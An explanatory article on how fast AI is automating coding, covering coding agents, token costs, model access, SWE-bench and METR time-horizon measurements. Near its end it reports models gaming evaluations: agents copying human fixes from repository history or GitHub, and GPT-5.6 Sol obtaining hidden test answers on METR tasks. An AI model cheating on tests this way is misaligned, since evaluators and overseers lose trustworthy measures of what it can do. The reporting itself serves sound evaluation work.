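# How fast AI is automating coding, and what falling prices and changing access mean for software development

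## What does it mean to automate coding, and how is it measured?

Coding, or programming, means writing instructions that a computer can carry out. It is one part of software development, which also includes deciding what a program should do, designing it, testing it, reviewing colleagues' changes and keeping it working for years. In the 2020s programmers began to hand some of this work to large language models, which are AI systems that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text, including code, and produce text in response to a request. Early tools suggested the next few lines while a person typed. Later ones take a written description of a fault, search the code for its cause, edit the files and test the result while the person does something else.

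The common claim that "AI is automating coding" may refer to AI's test scores, how much code it writes, or its effect on working hours or jobs. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for another.

### One job, from bug report to merged change

.NET is a free platform that millions of developers use to build software. Microsoft maintains it and keeps its core code in a public repository, a shared store of files with a record of every change, on the code-hosting site GitHub. Microsoft's account of using an AI tool there for ten months describes a small repair. A developer on the team had run into a fault in the code that decodes Base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. The decoder should skip spaces and line breaks, but when the encoded text contained them and the memory reserved for the result was small, it could wrongly report that the result would not fit. He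 filed an issue (a bug report) with a few lines of code that reproduced the fault and a short comment on where it was.

A few minutes later a colleague assigned the issue to GitHub's Copilot coding agent. The agent found where the code lacked a condition, added it, wrote a few tests and opened a pull request, which is a proposed change that maintainers review and then merge or reject. The reviewers asked for more tests, the agent added them, and the change was merged. The developer who had reported the fault later realised that it had other variants, so he reopened the issue and fixed them in a second pull request. The agent's fix was correct and stayed in place, but it covered only the reported case.

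The model is the part of the agent that wrote the fix. It takes in text and produces text, which it processes as tokens, short pieces that each correspond to a number. Training produces the model, and running the trained model to get output is called inference. On its own, a model cannot open files or retain information from one run to the next.

The scaffold does everything else. It is the software around the model that gives it tools and runs its working loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold first assembles a prompt: standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then outputs either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a search of the repository for the word "Base64". The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole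 prompt back to the model. The next requests might be to read a file, then make an edit, then run the tests. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of course slides from UT Austin, stresses that nothing on the disk changes until the scaffold runs the tool.

A coding agent consists of a model and a scaffold, which many people call a "harness". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the program that runs the loop, but notes that usage has not settled. The distinction matters little outside model training, so "scaffold" can refer to both.

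How well a coding agent performs depends a good deal on the environment it works in. When the .NET team first switched the agent on, network restrictions kept it from downloading the packages the code needs, so it submitted changes it could neither compile nor test. The team then opened the necessary connections and wrote instructions for building the code. Microsoft credits that preparation, rather than a better model, for the improvement that followed.

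Tests do much of the checking in this kind of work. A test suite is a collection of small programs that each run part of the code and compare the result with the expected one. For the Base64 fault, a test could give the decoder text containing a line break and just enough memory for the result, then check that decoding succeeds. The agent runs the suite, and a line such as "2 failed, 14 passed" becomes part of the model's next prompt. Tests catch only what their writers thought of, which is why they missed the other variants of the fault. Tests can also be wrong. The .NET team found that the agent sometimes wrote tests that treated an existing bug as the correct behaviour.

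People did the rest. One person found and reproduced the bug, another judged it suitable for the agent, and reviewers checked the result. Microsoft's setup guide, *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, describes human review as compulsory. The agent's pull requests start as drafts, a human must approve them before they merge, and the person who requested the work cannot approve them.

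### Turning the job into an exam

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, so it can be used to compare models. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best known for coding, uses real issues from popular Python projects. The agent gets the issue and the code from before it was fixed. Its answer counts as correct only if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still pass.

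Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial and advises running several, because the same agent may solve a problem once and fail it the next time. The score then depends heavily on how successes are counted. If an agent succeeds on 75% of trials and the trials are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. The first measure suits settings where someone can pick out a successful attempt, and the second suits settings where every attempt has to work. Under either measure, the score also depends on the scaffold, so the same model can score differently with different scaffolds.

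An exam of this sort covers only the middle part of the work in the Base64 story. Someone has already found the bug, described it and decided it should be fixed, and no reviewer sends the answer back to ask for more tests.

### Four claims in one phrase

"Coding is being automated" can mean that models pass programming tests, that AI writes a large share of new code, that a project needs fewer human hours, or that fewer programmers have jobs. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a similar series of stages: AI writes 90% of the lines of code, then all of them, then does 90% of the tasks that software engineers do today, then all of those tasks, and finally demand for engineers falls by 90%. He complained that listeners had mistaken his forecast about lines of code for one about jobs, two things he called "worlds apart."

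Benchmark scores, which have risen steeply, bear directly on the claim about tests, as do measurements of how long a task a model can complete, based on the time it would take a person. It is still unclear whether the tests resemble real programming work and whether the models saw the answers in training.

The share of code that AI writes depends on which code is counted. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and later that year he said this had come true inside Anthropic. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, disputed this. Its guess was that the average was nearer half for lines merged into a shared code base, and nearer 90% if scripts run once and thrown away are also counted. Both counts are defensible, so a percentage means little without its definition. Even a well-defined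 percentage doesn't measure time saved, because a model makes it easy to produce code that hardly anyone needs. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel made the same objection to Amodei, pointing out that compilers, which translate a programmer's text into machine instructions, could be said to write all the lines of software already.

The cleanest way to measure how AI changes the human hours spent on coding is to randomly assign similar tasks to be done with or without AI and record all the time people spend on each, including describing the job, reviewing the result and repairing it later. Leaving out review time can make AI appear to save hours when it adds them. One .NET engineer spent less time per pull request when he opened nine from his phone during a flight, but Microsoft estimates that they created five to nine hours of review work for his team, which raised his colleagues' time per pull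 request.

Employment depends on both the hours per project and the number of projects people want. Suppose an industry completes 100 projects a year at 1,000 hours each, or 100,000 hours of work. If AI halves the hours per project and the number of projects stays the same, half the work disappears. If cheaper software raises demand to 200 projects, the total returns to 100,000 hours, and at 300 projects the industry has to hire. Amodei described the same choice for employers in remarks reported by Fortune (2026), saying that companies can do the same with fewer resources or do more with the same resources. The relevant evidence is payroll data, job advertisements and wages for programmers, compared with those for similar occupations because hiring also changes for reasons unrelated to AI.

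### From tokens to the cost of a task

AI companies usually charge software developers by the token, with one price for input (the text that goes into the model) and a higher one for output. The cost per task is the number of tokens of each kind times the price for that kind, added together.

Agents use many input tokens because the model has no memory, so the scaffold has to send the whole history again at every step. In an invented example, the first prompt is 10,000 tokens long and each step adds another 10,000, of which the model writes 1,000. Over ten steps, the model reads 10,000 + 20,000 + … + 100,000 = 550,000 tokens and writes 10,000. At $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the input costs $5.50 and the output $0.50, for a total of $6. Doubling the number of steps to twenty raises the input to 2.1 million tokens and the total cost to $22, nearly four times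 as much.

Caching reduces this cost. If a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the previous one, the provider can reuse its earlier computation and charge less for that text. With cached input at $1 per million tokens, the ten-step job costs $1.95 and the twenty-step job $4.90. Caching lowers only the bill, since the model still processes every token, as *FlowPlan* (2026) points out.

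An attempt also costs less than a finished task. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, note the standing complaints that users learn what an agent costs only when the job ends, and that they pay even if it fails. If an attempt costs $2 and half of all attempts succeed, a finished task costs $4 in tokens on average. If a programmer paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes checking each attempt, that adds $20 per finished task.

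Several statements about "the price of AI" that sound contradictory can all be true if some refer to price per token and others to cost per task. The example below follows an invented firm over two successive years, with one combined price for input and output tokens each year.

| | Year 1: model A | Year 2: model B (new, stronger) | Year 2: model C (new, small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 60% | 80% | 60% |
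| Price per million tokens | $10 | $8 | $2 |
| Tokens per task | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Cost per task | $5 | $8 | $1 |
| Tasks per month | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Monthly bill | $5,000 | $8,000 | $3,000 |

The price per token of the best model fell by 20%. The price at constant capability, which is the lowest price at which a buyer can reach a fixed score (60% here), fell by 80%. But a task on the best model became more expensive because model B uses twice as many tokens, and the firm's total spending rose from $5,000 to $11,000 a month because it gave the models more work. Real-world prices for a given level of ability have also fallen quickly.

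Conversely, models with the same list price can differ in cost per task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, yet OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra cost far less per task than Fable on a test of professional work. But OpenAI ran the models at different reasoning settings, with Fable at its maximum and Astra at a level called "xhigh", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

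### Who can use a model, and on what terms

As of early December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 family. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), all of them are closed-weight, meaning the companies keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) on machines they control.

A subscription lets a person or team use such a model for a regular fee, up to some limit. A paid interface, or API, lets a customer's own software send prompts to the model and charges for each token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* is available both ways. Subscribers pay nothing extra for another task until they reach the limit, while API customers pay for every task, so how expensive the same model seems can depend on how a programmer pays for it.

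When a model's release is restricted, being able to pay for it does not guarantee access. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model and list price as Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but Anthropic offers it mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. Ordinary users of Fable 5.2 face a milder restriction, because Anthropic's system sends many questions on those subjects to less capable models.

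Open-weight models are models that anybody can download and run. The owner of a copy does not depend on the developer to keep the service going. Users of Anthropic's earlier Fable 5 did, and the company announced that access had become unavailable and later that it had restored it. But running an open-weight model can require expensive hardware. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running DeepSeek v3, a leading Chinese open-weight model at the time, took eight specialised chips at about $32,000 each, or $256,000 before the cost of servers. Users who cannot afford this can rent the machines by the hour or pay a hosting company by the token, much as they would for a closed model.

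## How fast are scores on software engineering benchmarks rising?

On the best-known test of whether AI can repair real software, the top score rose from about a third of the tasks in August 2024 to 97% in September 2026. On a harder successor, the best published score rose from 23% to 93% in fourteen months. But different organisations produced these figures with different scaffolds, and many of the tasks were faulty, so the scores are a less reliable measure of the speed of progress than they appear.

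### How a code change becomes a test question

The tasks in SWE-bench, released in 2023, are issues from 12 public Python projects. For each one, somebody had already written a pull request that resolved the issue and included tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, an algebra library. A user had reported that the function kernS crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The pull request that fixed the crash added a test that runs the function on that text and checks the result.

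To turn this repair into a task, the benchmark's makers run the project's tests on the code from just before and just after the repair. They keep the tests that go from failing to passing, such as the one for kernS, and those that pass both times. An agent's solution must pass all of these tests, but it need not resemble the human repair. The agent is given neither the tests nor that repair.

Because software can do most of this, the original set was large, with 2,294 tasks according to the company blog Digital Applied (2026). The drawback is that programmers wrote the tests to check one particular repair, often after a discussion that the agent never sees. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user points out that a function ignores one of its settings and asks whether he has missed something. The hidden test passes only if the new code issues a warning in the exact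 words that the maintainers later chose, so an agent could fix the function correctly and still fail.

### SWE-bench Verified, from 33% to 97%

Early scores were low and depended heavily on the scaffold. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of tasks with an early scaffold that retrieved relevant text and passed it to the model, and 28.3% with a later, more elaborate one. In August 2024, the best agents solved 20% of the full benchmark.

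OpenAI suspected that impossible tasks were holding the scores down, so it had 93 Python developers check 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three developers judged each task, and OpenAI removed any task to which at least one of them had a serious objection. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, mostly because the tests might reject valid solutions or because the issue was too vague. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks to make SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, which had solved 16% of the original set, solved 33.2% of the new one.

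Most of these tasks are small. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take an experienced programmer less than 15 minutes and only 45 more than an hour. A perfect score would show that a model can make short, well-described repairs to Python code.

By September 2026, models were close to that. On *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard run by the AI testing company Vals AI, every model uses the same simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line. Claude Opus 5 came first with 97.0%, or 485 tasks. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 482, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 481. A four-task gap is too small to rank the three models. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new releases because it is saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate the best models.

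Much of the recent gain came on longer tasks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, solved 84% of the tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes but only 26% of those estimated to take one to four hours. Claude Opus 5 solved 98% and 90%, respectively. However, the one-to-four-hour group has only 42 tasks, and only three tasks are longer.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores months before Claude Opus 5 reached 97%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains that the company stopped because flawed tests often caused the remaining failures and models had seen some of the answers in training.

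For the first of these, OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests check for details that are not in the issue. For example, a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, can be solved in many ways, but its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so any solution that gives the function another name fails. Other tests check for fixes that the task doesn't describe. One task is based on a SymPy pull request that fixed three bugs, and it describes only one of them, but its tests check all three.

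The faulty tasks come to about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that wrote good code but knew nothing beyond the issue and the project's files should therefore have had trouble scoring much above 84%. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the 82. Some of those passes may come from good guesses about what a project's maintainers would want, and some probably come from memory.

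The second problem is contamination, which means that a test's questions or answers have ended up in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially prone to it because both the code and the repairs are public. OpenAI first noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a note that Django, the web framework involved, had added such a setting around version 4.1.

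OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for 15 turns, using different approaches to find out what they had memorized. Given a fragment of one issue, GPT-5.2 produced the human-written fix, including the new condition it added. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the fix, including line numbers.

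Questioning a model can show that it knows an answer, but not how often it uses that answer when working on the task, so nobody can simply subtract the effect of contamination from the scores. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen before. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive for wanting to retire the test, since a leaked test can make a company's rivals look better. But OpenAI's evidence also counted against its own model, and the company published the examples.

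### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 code bases. Of these, 731 are public, 858 are held back by Scale for its own use, and 276 come from start-ups' private code. The human solutions are larger than those in Verified, changing an average of 107 lines across four files. Where an issue was vague, people rewrote it as a problem statement with a list of requirements instead of discarding it.

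Scale also tried to prevent contamination. It took the public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Scale hoped AI companies would leave such code out of their training data. The start-ups' code was never on the internet.

At launch, the best scores on the public set were 23.3% for GPT-5 and 23.1% for Claude Opus 4.1, when leading models were solving over 70% of Verified. In Scale's comparison with private code, GPT-5 fell from 23.1% to 14.9% and Claude Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 17.8%. Scale treats the drop as a sign of how well models handle unseen code, but it could equally mean that the start-ups' tasks are harder, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

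Scores on SWE-bench Pro have since risen. Claude Fable 5 reached 80.3% in June 2026. The *SWE-bench Pro* page on LLM Reference, a site that collects published results, lists 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.0% for Claude Fable 5.2. Both scores come from the technical documents that Anthropic publishes with its models. OpenAI has moved on to other tests, and the benchmarks it charted for GPT-6.2 Astra do not include SWE-bench Pro, according to the list in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* by the AI blogger Zvi.

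Pro has much the same faults as Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. A first automatic pass marked 286 as suspect. After AI agents examined those in detail, a researcher made the final decisions and found 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each suspect task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

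Broken tasks can lower a score, when overly strict tests reject good solutions, or raise it, when thin tests accept incomplete ones. The engineers considered thin tests the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Anthropic does not state which tasks it used. If it used the public set, a score of 93.0% means Claude Fable 5.2 failed about 51 tasks, far fewer than the number of broken ones, so it must have passed most of the broken tasks. The reasons may include thin tests, good guesses and leaked answers.

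Benchmarks other than SWE-bench have these problems too. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed a batch of AI benchmarks. It verified one, judged three to be flawed and could not find enough information to judge another four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### Why one model gets several scores

Scale runs its own leaderboard for the public tasks, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. In November 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had the top score, 61.5% (plus or minus 3.1 points). Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is more than 30 points higher, but the leaderboard doesn't include that model or Claude Opus 5.5, so the gap reflects the older models on the leaderboard as well as different test conditions.

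Models that several organisations have tested allow a fairer comparison. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research group, reran the public tasks with Terminus-2, a plain command-line scaffold, and also ran OpenAI's models in OpenAI's own Codex. The table compares the results in CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* with Scale's, which use mini-SWE-agent for these two models.

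| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 59.1% | 51.9% |
| Terminus-2 | 50.5% | 56.7% |
| Codex | 54.7% | not tested |
| Developer's own figure | 57.7% | 53.4% |

GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by seven points on Scale's leaderboard, but trails it by six in the Center for AI Safety's runs with Terminus-2. The choice of scaffold reverses the ranking, even though both scaffolds are simple and neither belongs to the models' developers. The developers' own figures lie between the independent ones, so they show no sign of inflation.

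Differences can be even larger, as when GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2. But models don't always score higher in their own company's scaffold. On the Vals leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of tasks with mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% with Codex.

Scores also depend on the limits set for the agent, since an agent that runs out of turns fails even if it was about to find the answer. GPT-5 scored 23.3% when SWE-Bench Pro launched but has 41.8% on Scale Labs' current leaderboard. Some of the leaderboard's results come from runs with a cost limit and at most 50 turns, while the rest allow 250 turns and any cost. Looser limits probably explain much of GPT-5's rise, though its current entry also specifies a high reasoning setting.

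Most recent models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason, and testers handle it differently. Anthropic's Pro figures are averages of five attempts at maximum effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports each model's best score at any effort level. Vals AI mostly uses the developer's default.

In some set-ups, an agent with a command line could also copy the human fix, either by searching the history that usually comes with a code base or by downloading the fixed version from GitHub. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub before its runs, but warns that stronger models may find other ways to get the fix. Agents also cheat on longer tests.

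Testing every model in mini-SWE-agent makes the models easier to compare, but few developers use that scaffold. The Coding Agent Index in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) instead tests each model in a product that people would use, so its scores reflect both the model and the scaffold. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 67 in Codex.

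### Harder tests

Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel AI, checks whether code works and also uses two AI models to judge its quality, which hidden tests don't measure. The judges consider, among other things, whether a change is bloated and whether it follows the code base's conventions. Snorkel calls a solution that meets both requirements "tasteful". *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place in July, each with tasteful solutions to 33 of 95 tasks, or 34.7%. All three succeeded on only 13 of the tasks, and at least one succeeded on 55.

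Claude Opus 5's score rises to 62.1% when solutions only have to work. Ehrenberg calls that a 40% improvement on its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, which puts the older model at about 44%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 30.5% on tasteful solutions. The share of tasks with working code therefore grew by about 18 points, while the share with code that was also well made grew by four. The two models ran at different effort settings and the judges are themselves AI models, so the exact numbers should be read with some caution. But quality seems to have improved much more slowly than correctness, which fits with reports that human maintainers reject a good deal of code that passes its tests.

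How much a new model improves scores also depends on the test. On APEX-SWE, which covers building and connecting systems and finding faults in running ones, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports scores of 65.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 45.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, each with a margin of error of about six points. On Senior SWE-Bench, the same two models are four points apart.

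The newest models show the same unevenness. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work through a command line, OpenAI reports 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 67.6%, barely above Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%, according to Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. On ProgramBench, Fable 5.2 scored 85.6%, below Opus 5.5's 91.2%. On FrontierSWE v2, it scored 69.9%, against 56.3% for Claude Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Someone could cite these results selectively to argue for either rapid progress or a plateau.

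AI agents score lower on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. The rate was 25% for programming work on the code that runs trained models for users. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving, because they favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can score. OpenAI's figures support his claim about ability, but they are weaker evidence for his claim about improvement, since success on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

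### From scores to a rate of progress

Even if all the tests were sound and everyone ran them the same way, percentage scores would be an awkward measure of pace because they cannot go above 100. A model that scores 90% can gain at most 10 more points, however much it improves.

One way around this is to count failures. Going from 90% to 95% adds only five points but halves the number of failed tasks. Another is to use the odds, the share of successes divided by the share of failures. A rise from 5% to 10% and a rise from 90% to 95% both multiply the odds by 2.1, so this measure treats the two ends of the scale alike. The table applies all three measures to the best published scores on SWE-bench Pro.

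| | GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (about 8 months) | Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2 (5 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 23.3% to 80.3% | 80.3% to 93.0% |
| Points gained per month | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| Time for failures to halve | 4.1 months | 3.3 months |
| Time for odds to double | 2.1 months | 2.9 months |

Progress slowed by almost two thirds when measured in percentage points and moderately when measured by the odds of success, but it sped up when measured by the number of failures. No single measure is correct, because each assumes something different about how much harder the last tasks are than the first. The results also depend on the starting score. Using GPT-5's later score of 41.8% instead of 23.3% lowers the gain over the first eight months to 4.8 points a month and raises the time for failures to halve to 5.1 months. For scores near the top, faulty tests invalidate the calculation,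 since a model may have to write the wrong code to pass the last few tasks.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines results from many benchmarks, only some of which test coding, into a single scale. The scale has no maximum, so scores can keep rising after individual tests saturate. It can compare a 2024 model that took only an easy test with a 2026 model that took only a hard one, as long as other models have taken both, because their results show how much harder the second test is.

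Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, above the earlier trend. Zvi puts its lead over the next model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 3.6 points, or about three months of progress at the usual pace. The lead lasted less than two weeks. On November 17, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

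The index is better evidence of continued fast progress than any SWE-bench score, but it has weaknesses. Faults in the tests it combines also affect the index, and its values change. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 in one article and 166 in its October newsletter. A general score can also hide differences between fields. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software engineering, 164 to 167. Nor does a point on the index correspond to any amount of programming. To measure that, researchers need a scale with a unit people already understand, such as the hours a task would take a human expert.

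## How long a programming task can a model finish?

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, measures AI models by their "50% time horizon". This is how long a human expert would take on tasks that a model should complete half the time. In March 2023, the best model's horizon was about four minutes. By February 2026 it was about 12 hours, and by that autumn it was roughly a working week. But METR's tasks are tidier than most real programming, and its recent figures have very wide margins of error.

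According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has about 30 staff and gets most of its money from private philanthropies. AI companies give it computing credits but no cash, and it helps test their models in return. Investors now follow its chart of time horizons as closely as researchers do.

### From test results to hours

To compare models released years apart, METR combined three sets of tasks and graded each task by how long it takes people, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The easiest set has 66 single steps of software work that take one to 30 seconds. The hardest set, RE-Bench, has research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours.

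In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes one of the longer tasks, which is to write code that processes payments from different time zones and in different currencies while avoiding duplicates. The specification is 3,000 words, and experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

METR times a task by paying professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. They have about five years of experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts'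 estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

An agent then attempts every task six times, within limits on time and tokens, and a program scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve to them, which gives the chance of success P on a task that takes a person time t:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and b that best fit the agent's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, lengthening a task from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as lengthening it from ten hours to twenty.

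*tdko's Shortform* (2025), on LessWrong, lists GPT-5's results from August 2025, for example, as a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the exponential term in the formula must equal 1/4 when t is 25. The difference between the two logarithms is then 2.45, which makes b about 0.56. The formula can now give the chance of success for a task of any other length. For an eight-hour task, the difference is −1.81, the exponential term is 2.8 and P is 1/3.8, or 26%. For a ten-minute task, P is 89%.

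The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

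### From seven months to about four

METR introduced the method in March 2025 and reported that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It re-estimated the trend in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, which show how far the estimates might move with a different sample of tasks.

| | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks |
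|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks that METR timed on people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

When METR measured models on new tasks, the trend since 2019 stayed the same, partly because METR reused its old figures for the three earliest models. The doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, even though the models compared were mostly the same. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% to 214 minutes. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. A change to the software that runs the tests had a smaller effect.

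The long tasks most affect the newest models' time horizons but have the weakest human data. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a separate measure, implies nearly the same pace. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The index has recently risen about 14 points a year, at which pace the horizon would double every 130 days. This is only a partial check, since the rule comes from models METR had already measured.

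### When the tasks ran out

To measure a horizon well, METR needs some tasks that the model mostly solves and others that it mostly fails. The new tasks were soon too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* calls them "nearly saturated" only weeks after their release. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member describes forecasts they made on January 14, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, about five hours. By February, they considered their software engineering forecasts much too conservative.

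Claude Opus 4.6 came out that February. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which put the horizon for Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. This was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and it made progress seem to be speeding up. But the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", and Lee concluded that the acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

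The next record is only a rough estimate. METR estimated "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a different problem because it cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a flaw in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. The model's horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts the attempts in which it cheated.

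| How cheating counts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

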